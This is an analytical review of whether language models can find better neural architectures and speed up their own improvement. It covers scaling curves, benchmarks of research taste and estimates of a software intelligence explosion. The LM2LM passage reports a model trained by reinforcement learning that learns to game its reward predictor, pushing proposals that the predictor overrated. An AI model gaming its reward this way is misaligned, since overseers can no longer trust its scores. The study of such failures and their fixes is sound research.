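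The small test separated good modifications from bad ones better than it ranked the good ones. Seven modifications that scored above the transformer at 1.2 billion weights also did so at 3 billion, and two that did badly at the smaller size did badly again. But the order of the seven changed a great deal, with the best at the smaller size coming sixth at the larger. Most of these scores come from single runs, so some of the reshuffling is probably noise. One of the seven, the squared ReLU found by Google's Primer search, gained about one percentage point at 3 billion weights.

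A design can also fail in one test and work elsewhere. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. Raschka's *Attention Residuals* explains that with this technique, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the network instead learns how much each earlier layer's output should count. In the Tencent test, the technique lost six to seven points at both sizes. Yet Moonshot uses a version of it in its Kimi K3 model, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that in Moonshot's experiments this version matched ordinary connections with 20 percent less compute. The two groups tested different versions in different setups, so both results may be right. An automated search that had tried only the Tencent version would have discarded the idea.

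### When the curves cross

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten families of architecture by training more than 100 models, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion weights. The best design at one size was often not the best at another. The ten included the Evolved Transformer, which Google found by automated search in 2019. At the smallest size its loss was 2.45, slightly better than the ordinary transformer's 2.47. At the largest size its loss was 1.55, worse than the ordinary transformer's 1.49, even though the Evolved Transformer used more compute to process each text. The ordinary transformer rarely had the lowest loss, but it improved fastest with size.

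A made-up example shows how this misleads a search. Suppose that the loss of two designs depends on training compute as follows, where c is compute measured in multiples of the small test:

$$L_A = 1.9 + 2.0\,c^{-0.08}, \qquad L_B = 1.9 + 2.1\,c^{-0.09}.$$

| Compute (small test = 1) | Loss of design A | Loss of design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.900 | 4.000 |
| 100 | 3.284 | 3.287 |
| 10,000 | 2.857 | 2.817 |
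| 1,000,000 | 2.562 | 2.506 |

Design A clearly beats design B in the small test. Their curves cross at about 130 times the small test's compute, and at a million times, A would need about three times as much compute as B to reach the same loss. A search that keeps only the winners of the small test would discard B before testing it at the scales where it does better.

*Review Residuals* (2026), another way of combining the outputs of layers, showed a similar pattern. It was worse than the ordinary design at 60 million weights and better at 590 million, and its lead grew to about 0.016 in loss at a billion. That lead is small, and at the largest size it falls just short of statistical significance.

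In 2022, Tay and colleagues were worried about linear attention because Performer, one such design, barely improved with size. Newer forms of linear attention have since done well in large models, usually alongside some ordinary attention, so it would have been a mistake to give up on the whole family because of Performer's poor result.

### Gains that grow with compute

The transformer is the most important example of a gain that depends on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. They started with a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor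 of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the combined gain from all the tested changes was little more than a third of the product of their separate gains.

The group then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older recurrent networks, at a range of sizes up to 29 million weights. They fitted a curve to each:

$$L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}.$$

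Here C is the number of calculations in training, and 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's loss falls faster as C increases, and by these curves its efficiency gain over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Undoing the transformer's later refinements hardly changed the slope, which suggests they help by about the same factor at every size.

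Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360. It is the product of three factors:

- about 352 from replacing LSTMs with an early transformer;
- 3.7 from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on;
- 2.6 from everything else they counted.

Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. The architecture change then accounts for 72 percent of the gain, and it and the rebalancing together account for 88 percent.

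These figures are rough because they extrapolate curves from tiny networks over about 100,000 times more compute. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, although the two big changes would still account for most of it. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning.

The result is partly encouraging for automated search. At 10¹⁶ calculations, which is very little, the transformer was already about seven times as efficient as the LSTM, so a small test would have found it, though it would have understated the transformer's value. But if the fitted curves hold for even smaller networks, the LSTM would have been more efficient below around 10¹³ calculations. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some designs may look worse in every test researchers can afford and still be better at full size.

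Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives mixture-of-experts as another example of a gain that grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain, while two other studies estimated gains of 7 and 20 times for large training runs. The essay also argues that such designs become easier to find as compute grows. Someone who had never heard of the transformer could come up with a poor version of it today and still beat an LSTM by a wide margin. If that holds for the next architecture, an unskilled searcher with a lot of compute may do better than a skilled one with little.

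### What it costs to check

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard series of tests for new architectures. Researchers first train a design at five budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ calculations, then train it at a billion weights on about 160 billion tokens. The total computation depends heavily on how many settings they try, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. The table gives totals calculated from the paper's budgets, with GPT-4 for comparison.

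| Test of one design | Calculations |
|---|---|
| One run at the smallest budget | 10¹⁸ |
| One run at each of the five budgets | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Four to six model sizes at each budget | 6–9 × 10²⁰ |
| The same, with 16 combinations of settings for each size | about 10²² |
| A billion weights, reusing known settings | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| A billion weights, with a new search for settings | 1.6 × 10²² |
| A training run the size of GPT-4's | 2 × 10²⁵ |

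Training a thousand designs at the smallest budget takes less compute than training one design with a billion weights. Reusing an older design's settings saves a lot of compute, but it favours designs that resemble the old one, because an unusual architecture may need different settings. Stopping runs early is also risky. When Wang and colleagues compared learning rates, the one that was behind for most of the training finished ahead.

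The leading companies are much less constrained than the academic groups behind most published searches. Half of GPT-4's training compute would be enough for nearly 7,000 tests of billion-weight models with known settings. A test of that size is a small experiment for such a company, so its searches could find designs that look useless in public searches. But these tests would still be far smaller than today's biggest training runs, which use roughly 10²⁶ calculations, nearly 70,000 times as many as one billion-weight test.

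### Predicting the winner from several sizes

Researchers usually deal with crossing curves by testing each design at several sizes, fitting a curve to its results and extending that curve to larger sizes. In the example above, design A's lead shrinks from 0.10 in the small test to 0.04 with ten times the compute, which strongly suggests that B will overtake it.

Predictions from small runs can hold up well at larger scale, as a recent project at the Allen Institute for AI shows. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted loss curves for a transformer, a recurrent design and a hybrid of the two, using seven sizes from 60 million to a billion weights. The recurrent design had the lowest estimated loss at small sizes and the hybrid had the lowest at larger ones, so anyone relying on a single small test would have chosen the wrong design. The group then trained a hybrid with 7 billion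 weights, using more than 200 times the compute of the largest run behind the curves, and its loss was within 0.28 percent of the predicted value. The hybrid needed 35 percent fewer tokens to match a comparable transformer's loss on web text. That is a saving of about 1.5 times, close to the 1.7 times the curves implied.

The curves predicted each design's loss more precisely than the difference between designs. For a run of 10²² calculations, they gave the hybrid a lead of 0.042, but the plausible range went from a lead of 0.14 to a deficit of 0.06. Wang and colleagues' results have the same weakness. Their curves predicted losses at up to ten times the compute to within 0.5 percent, but the predictions were too high for one architecture and too low for the other, so a predicted gap between the two could be off by as much as 0.8 percent of the loss. Context-First DeltaNet's lead over the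 best human design is only about 0.7 percent. *Predictable Scaling* (2026), from Meta, tries to avoid the problem by predicting the gap directly, but for systems that recommend content rather than language models.

Lourie and colleagues think researchers have given up on small experiments too soon. They trained hundreds of networks, starting at 4 million weights, and found that small networks are very sensitive to their settings. They could fit a reliable curve when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but not when they tried 4 or 16. Large networks are less sensitive, so tuning matters most at the sizes where it takes the least compute. Training 256 networks with 4 million weights takes 1/256 as much compute as training one with a billion. Gundlach and colleagues tuned their networks rather lightly by this standard, which is another reason to treat the factor of 352 as approximate.

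To test their method, Lourie and colleagues asked whether transformers should normalise the numbers before or after each part of a layer, a question the field took nearly three years to settle in favour of "before". They reached the same answer with networks of up to 134 million weights, using the compute of a handful of billion-weight runs. However, they needed judgment to get there. The curves favoured "before" if both designs had the same lowest possible loss, but predicted that "after" would eventually win if each could have its own. They chose "before" partly because "after" was harder to tune, and they already knew the field's answer. Their caution about "after" seems justified, since HybridNorm, which collapsed at 3 billion weights in the Tencent test, normalises after one of the two parts of each layer.

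Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same text with the same loss have about the same abilities. Zhao and colleagues found an exception when they replaced the softmax step in attention with a simpler function. The loss rose by only 2.4 percent, but the average score on 12 benchmarks fell by 16 points. A search based only on loss would have rated this design nearly as good as the transformer.

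### What this means for a lucky find

A model that searches for better architectures by trial and error must either find one that also looks better when it is small or test designs at several sizes. Testing at several sizes loses much of the advantage of small trials. Testing each design at the smallest compute budget and again at ten times that budget takes 11 times as much compute. In the earlier example of 3,000 trials, the same total compute would cover only about 270 designs, and the chance of trying at least one good design would fall from 95 percent to about 24 percent. A search can save compute by giving the larger test only to designs that came close in the small one, but it would again miss good designs that are far behind in the small test.

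Success also becomes rarer as the tests get harder. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designed networks for recognising images. On a small dataset, 32 percent of its ideas succeeded. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, only 2 of 18 succeeded, and the better one raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 percent. On ImageNet the agent was trying to improve an already improved network, so the dataset's size may not be the only reason fewer ideas succeeded.

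Understanding why a design should work helps most when the design does badly in early tests. Merrill and colleagues argued from theory that hybrids can carry out computations that neither of their parts can do alone, and should therefore learn more from each word. Such an argument gives a company a reason to pay for a larger test even when the small one is disappointing. If a model found the same design by varying code at random, the disappointing score would be the only evidence about it.

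## Can models supply the ideas and the judgment?

An agent that searches for architectures needs good ideas and the judgment to know when a disappointing one deserves a larger test. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) splits research taste into two skills. Tactical taste is designing experiments and interpreting their results well once someone has chosen the problem, while strategic taste is choosing the problem well and noticing which surprises are worth investigating. Models now do very well on tests of tactical taste, at least when a program scores the results. The evidence on strategic taste is much thinner and mostly unfavourable.

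### Working towards a fixed score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small network and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

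The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models with each other and with a person is more informative because they all start from the same code. But the task needs little research judgment, because the goal never changes and a timer scores every attempt.

Agents did more of the research themselves in the safety project where they closed 97 percent of a performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two researchers. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment. But people had defined the score, so the agents could measure how much each idea helped. They also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in an ordinary week.

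### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step during an investigation. In real sessions from early 2026, where its researchers were using Claude to solve problems such as a training run that kept crashing, it found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

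Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong, a score above 50 percent doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the researcher. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose that this figure applies to Mythos Preview, and that a share f of a researcher's choices are poor ones. The model would then make the better choice in a share

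$$0.64f+0.20(1-f)$$

of all cases. That exceeds one half only if f is above 68 percent, and Anthropic's researchers presumably don't go wrong two times out of three.

The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence of progress, since both models were tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so luck could account for several points of the rise, and a Claude judge may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

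### TasteVal

In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people more carefully. It introduced eight AI research tasks and divided the work on each between two roles. The "Researcher", a model or a person, describes an experiment in words. The "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. A model therefore can't win just by being a better programmer. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

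Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one unused task. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small network trained on them predicts text well in all nine. The network's architecture is fixed.

They recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the field first. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure is how much compute a model needs to match that attempt. If the expert takes 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of two.

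Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

These figures measure how quickly a model catches up with the expert, not how far ahead it finishes. By final score, the best models have improved steadily since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of the recent acceleration. Models now match an expert's findings much sooner, but their results at the end of a run are improving more slowly.

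The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In an architecture search, where gains are often tiny, a model that rarely repeats experiments would keep many designs that scored well by chance.

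For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a "messy" version in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how they calculated it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, chance could explain either drop, and the experts, who never tried the messy versions, might have done worse on them too. Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly.

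### Neither the models nor the experts invented anything

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature. Nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including failed and rejected ones.

The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent followed a known recipe, 72 percent combined known components and 8 percent modified a known component. A 40-hour project with one chip evidently gives people little reason to invent, so it can't show whether models are worse than experts at inventing.

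The result also leaves room for the low success rates that a mass search could tolerate. If one experiment in a thousand contained an invention, the chance of finding none in 2,140 would be

$$0.999^{2140}\approx 0.12.$$

A search for architectures may not need this kind of invention. The transformer mostly rearranged known parts, so a strict judge might have classified it as a modification.

### Training a model to make better proposals

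Favaro and Clark suggest that research taste may be just another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. Part of that taste is predicting how experiments will turn out, because a researcher who can do that needs to run fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from crudely guessing that the last score will repeat and the unavoidable error from randomness.

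*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and several American universities, describes a way to use such predictions in training. Its method, LM2LM, uses reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, to propose changes to the architecture, training objective or optimiser of small language models. The reward depends on how much each change would lower the small model's loss.

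Measuring every reward would take too much compute. The researchers calculate that a typical training run would need 25,600 proposals, and that testing them all could take over a million hours of chip time and cost more than $16 million. LM2LM therefore has another model, GPT-6 Sol, predict the gain from each proposal after reading the records of 100 real experiments.

The danger is that the model will learn to please the predictor. If g is the real gain from a proposal and ĝ the predicted one, then on average

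$$\mathbb{E}[g]=\mathbb{E}[\hat g]+\mathbb{E}[g-\hat g].$$

Training rewards the predicted gain regardless of the predictor's error, so a model can get a higher reward by finding proposals that the predictor overrates. This happened when the researchers left the predictor's records unchanged. One change of optimiser harmed nanochat, but the predictor scored it as helpful, and the share of nanochat proposals that included it rose from 30 to 79 percent. By the end of an extended run, the predictor picked the better of two proposals only 37 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

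LM2LM avoids this by periodically pausing training to run some of the predictor's top-rated proposals. It adds the real results to the predictor's records, so the predictor learns about its mistakes before training can exploit them much further. With these corrections, the predictor picked the better proposal 61 to 69 percent of the time.

That was accurate enough to be useful. The researchers then tested the proposals with real training runs on tasks they had held back. For models that predict the next word, the trained Qwen's average proposal lowered the loss by 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6 Sol's. Before its training, Qwen's average proposal had made the models worse. In a separate experiment, the method also beat GPT-6 Sol on a family of models the researchers had kept out of training entirely.

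So a model can learn to choose better experiments, and what it learns carries over to somewhat different models. But when GPT-6 Sol could read 300 real results, the trained model beat it in only 52 percent of situations, so the trained model's higher average came from larger gains in some of them. Even after training, 39 percent of its proposals did harm.

This training method depends on real results to correct the predictor. A small network produces a result in hours or days, but a choice between research programmes might take years to produce one, and there would be few past cases to learn from.

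### When the agent has to decide what counts as an answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a whole research project. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent and asked researchers who wrote the original paper to review what the agent produced. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

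One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a budget for experiments based on the authors' estimates of what each question needed. The reviewers gave the papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

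The agents did the engineering well. They fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. They also began with good ideas. Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

The agents responded poorly when those ideas ran into problems. They started with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped it when the results were weak. In the data project, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it tried to show that no such detector could exist instead of looking for a seventh approach. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

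The agents regularly sent drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Abandoning ambitious ideas after weak tests would be a serious fault in an agent searching for architectures. If a design helped only in large models, such an agent would discard it on the first day.

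The test has several weaknesses. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents had to submit something, which may have encouraged negative results. No human expert tried to answer either question in six days, so we don't know how well one would have done. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will happen soon, and Narayanan is on the team.

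To check whether the model or its harness caused the poor results, they repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. It improved by using real data, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also spent its whole model budget in just over two days. They could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

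### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI has tested newer models on the jobs its employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff grade the results by the standard they expect of one another. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

A month later, Hong (2026) reported on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

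In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That could be a particular problem in a closed loop, where only the models would choose which results to keep.

Choosing between research projects is closer to strategic taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for agreement between researchers. But experts can be wrong about which ideas will work, so a model would score lower for spotting a promising idea they had overlooked.

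### Why the results disagree

Some tests had worse results partly because they used weaker models. Opus 4.8 wrote the rejected papers, and the later Opus 5.5 has the best result on TasteVal. But Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8 and couldn't distinguish it from the best expert (its multiplier was 0.84, with a range from 0.45 to 1.78). The same model was about as good as an expert at choosing experiments to raise a fixed score, but when it had to decide what would answer the question, it wrote papers that experts firmly rejected. Fable 5.2 is newer than any model in TasteVal and still falls short of Epoch's standard.

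| Test | What people decided in advance | Who or what judged success | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training-speed task | The goal and the score | A timer and correctness checks | Up to Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic's next-step test | The problem under investigation | A Claude model that saw the outcome | Up to Mythos Preview |
| TasteVal | The goal and the score | A program, using hidden data | Up to Opus 5.5 |
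| LM2LM | The goal and the score | The loss after real training runs | A specially trained Qwen3.8-27B |
| Shadow evaluations | The research question | Authors of the original papers | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Epoch's work tests | The assignment | Epoch's staff | Up to Fable 5.2 |

The kind of scoring seems to matter more. An agent with a reliable score can make up for mediocre judgment by making more attempts, but without one it has to work out for itself what good research would look like. The most direct evidence comes from the messy version of TasteVal, which removed the score but kept the same tasks and models. The multiplier fell by half or more.

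The standard of comparison also differs. TasteVal compares models with people who had the same time and compute. The shadow evaluations compare six days of work with papers that took people months, which is a much harder test.

The term "open-ended" covers very different tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In one example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Claude had to work out how to find it, but had a clear standard for success, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did not.

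In all six tests, people made the most important choice, which was what to work on. The tests provide little evidence about whether a model could choose a research direction that proves valuable years later.

### What the mathematical results add

The strongest evidence that models can produce good ideas comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the previous six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the help of internal Claude models.

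In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these were full solutions and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6 percent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21 percent were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by checking many cases.

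Some of these proofs connected distant parts of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field called ergodic theory. He found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he considers as different as could be. The model had found new uses for a trick that came from Sauer. If a better architecture could come from applying a known idea in an unexpected place, this is very encouraging evidence that a model could find one.

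However, people supplied the problems, and posing a good problem also takes judgment. Many of the earlier AI results came from the list of Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, had to work out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated unclearly (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Epoch AI has its own collection of open problems, chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. According to *About FrontierMath*, it asks mathematicians how significant each problem is.

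To prove a hard theorem, a model also has to decide for itself which intermediate results to aim for and when to give up on an approach, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly. But in mathematics it can check each step by logic, without running an experiment. A correct proof also stays correct, whereas an architecture that performs better in a small network may perform worse in a large one.

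How relevant the mathematical results are to AI research depends on whether someone can pose the research problem in advance. People can do so for a better architecture by asking for a network that reaches a lower loss than the transformer with the same compute. The test takes a lot of compute and is sometimes misleading, but the goal is clear. Researchers could have posed the problem that led from recurrent networks to the transformer in a similar way, because they already knew that reading one word at a time was slow. The mathematical results are therefore a good reason to think models could find an architecture of this kind if they had enough compute to test their ideas properly.

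A new paradigm can be harder to specify. To search for continual learning, researchers would first have to decide what a system should remember, for how long, and how to tell whether it has understood something or only stored it. If they chose poorly, even an excellent problem-solver would work toward the wrong goal. Today's paradigm depended on such a choice. For decades before 2018, researchers had been measuring how well programs predict the next word, but few expected that improving this score would produce a system that could write software. The important step was to see that the score was worth pursuing so far, and nobody had set that as a problem to solve.

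## Does each discovery make the next one come sooner?

Suppose a language model finds a better architecture, and the system built on it is a better researcher. The loop speeds up only if the new system finds the next improvement in less time than it took to find the first. Being a better researcher shortens the search, but the next improvement is usually harder to find, and either effect could be stronger.

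### A series of waits

Suppose each discovery makes research g times as fast as before, and each takes d times as much work as the last. Each wait is then d/g times as long as the one before. The table shows illustrative waits in months, assuming the first discovery takes 24 months and each one doubles the speed of research (g = 2).

| Discovery | Wait if d = 1.5 | Wait if d = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
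| First | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 18 | 30 |
| Third | 13.5 | 37.5 |
| Fourth | 10.1 | 46.9 |

With d = 1.5, each wait is three-quarters of the last. However many discoveries there are, the waits add up to at most

$$\frac{24}{1-1.5/2}=96\text{ months}.$$

In theory, this allows an unlimited number of discoveries within eight years, though in practice something would stop the series first. With d = 2.5, research still doubles in speed with each discovery, but the work needed for the next one more than doubles, so the waits get longer. In both cases, the AI keeps improving its successor.

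Researchers usually combine g and d into one number, the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency grows as effort to the power r, and each discovery multiplies efficiency by g and cumulative effort by d, then $g=d^{\,r}$, so

$$r=\frac{\ln g}{\ln d}.$$

This assumes that research speeds up in proportion to software efficiency. The waits between discoveries shrink whenever r is above 1. In the example, r is about 1.71 when d is 1.5 and about 0.76 when d is 2.5.

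The size of each step doesn't matter much, so small improvements could sustain a loop as long as they didn't become much harder to find. Context-First DeltaNet, the best-supported architecture that language models have found so far, has an efficiency gain of perhaps 15 percent, and five such gains would double efficiency. If r were 1.71, the next gain of that size would take about 8.5 percent more work, but each wait would be about 6 percent shorter than the last.

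The total time depends heavily on the first wait, because every later wait is a multiple of it. At the faster rate in the table, the total is four times the first wait, so all the discoveries would fit into three years only if the first took nine months or less. If the first takes two years, the total will be at least two years, however quickly the others follow.

Training time also limits the loop. Suppose every new architecture needs a four-month training run, however good the researcher is. The waits in the faster series become 28, 22, 17.5 and 14.1 months, and eventually level off at four months, so there could never be more than three generations a year. At that rate, if each generation doubled efficiency, efficiency would still rise eightfold every year, but progress would no longer accelerate.

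### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate r from past research. They assume AI can already do all the work of AI research, and ask whether software alone would then improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In their example, each wait is three-quarters as long as the one before, as in the faster series above, but the first wait is two months, so the whole series takes eight months instead of eight years.

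They can estimate r from human research because people's work also adds to cumulative effort. They divide the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of efficiency. If effort doubles every twelve months and efficiency every eight, r is 1.5. The table lists the central estimates they collected, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning under constraints | 1.1 |
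| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields, but its estimate plausibly ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published in the field, which ignores changes in how good they were. The figure for algorithms in general is rougher still. It compares a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science degrees.

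Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgment. Most of these figures leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better harnesses, which might double r. They also leave out new abilities, which might double it again. This gives a best guess for r of about 1 to 4. But researchers had more compute every year while they made these gains, and they would not in a loop with fixed hardware, so Eth and Davidson cut the range to about 0.5 to 2. They put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 percent if hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows things down.

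That range covers both columns of the first table, so it leaves open whether the waits would shrink. Each adjustment is also large enough to move r across 1. The reduction for fixed hardware looks well founded, at least for architectures. Eth and Davidson asked whether growing compute had made advances such as the transformer possible, and Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew enormously with compute. If compute had not grown, most of that gain would not have appeared. However, today's data centres are so large that researchers may not yet have found all the designs that work best at this scale.

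Software can't improve forever on fixed chips, so r must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect that to happen just above human level. They roughly estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, and that the largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly a hundred times as many.

Progress could also be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. In one scenario, automated researchers, who might do as much work as millions of people, achieve the first doubling in a month. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year, which by a rough estimate is similar to the current pace of AI progress with hardware included. Progress would then keep slowing. With r at 3, the three doublings after the first take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. In both cases, the speed of the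 first year depends heavily on the assumption that the first doubling takes only a month.

Eth and Davidson think training time would delay an explosion without preventing it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could cut the run to a third of its length and still train with the equivalent of ten times the compute. If the first run took two months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the last, all the runs together would take at most eight months. If each took 90 percent as long, the limit would be 20 months. But developers couldn't use the same part of a gain to train better researchers. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

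They also suggest avoiding long training runs by improving harnesses or adjusting trained models. That would help a loop that improves software in general, but it would be of little use to one that depends on new architectures, because these usually need training from scratch.

### Whether compute sets the limit

The hardest part of estimating r for fixed hardware is deciding how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. A careful researcher may need one experiment where a careless one needs ten, but even the best researcher has to test some ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this substitution from AI companies' spending.

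Their model describes the rate at which algorithms improve as

$$\dot A=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda}.$$

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for research, L is research labour, including work done by AI, and θ is a constant. The function F combines compute and labour into one measure of research effort. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects the rate of later progress, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once.

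The answer depends mainly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. When σ is above 1, a large supply of either input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much of the other is added.

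- If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1. As long as φ is below 1, this is the same as requiring r = λ/(1 − φ) to exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, compute reduces r by its share of research effort. If compute and labour count equally, r has to exceed 2.
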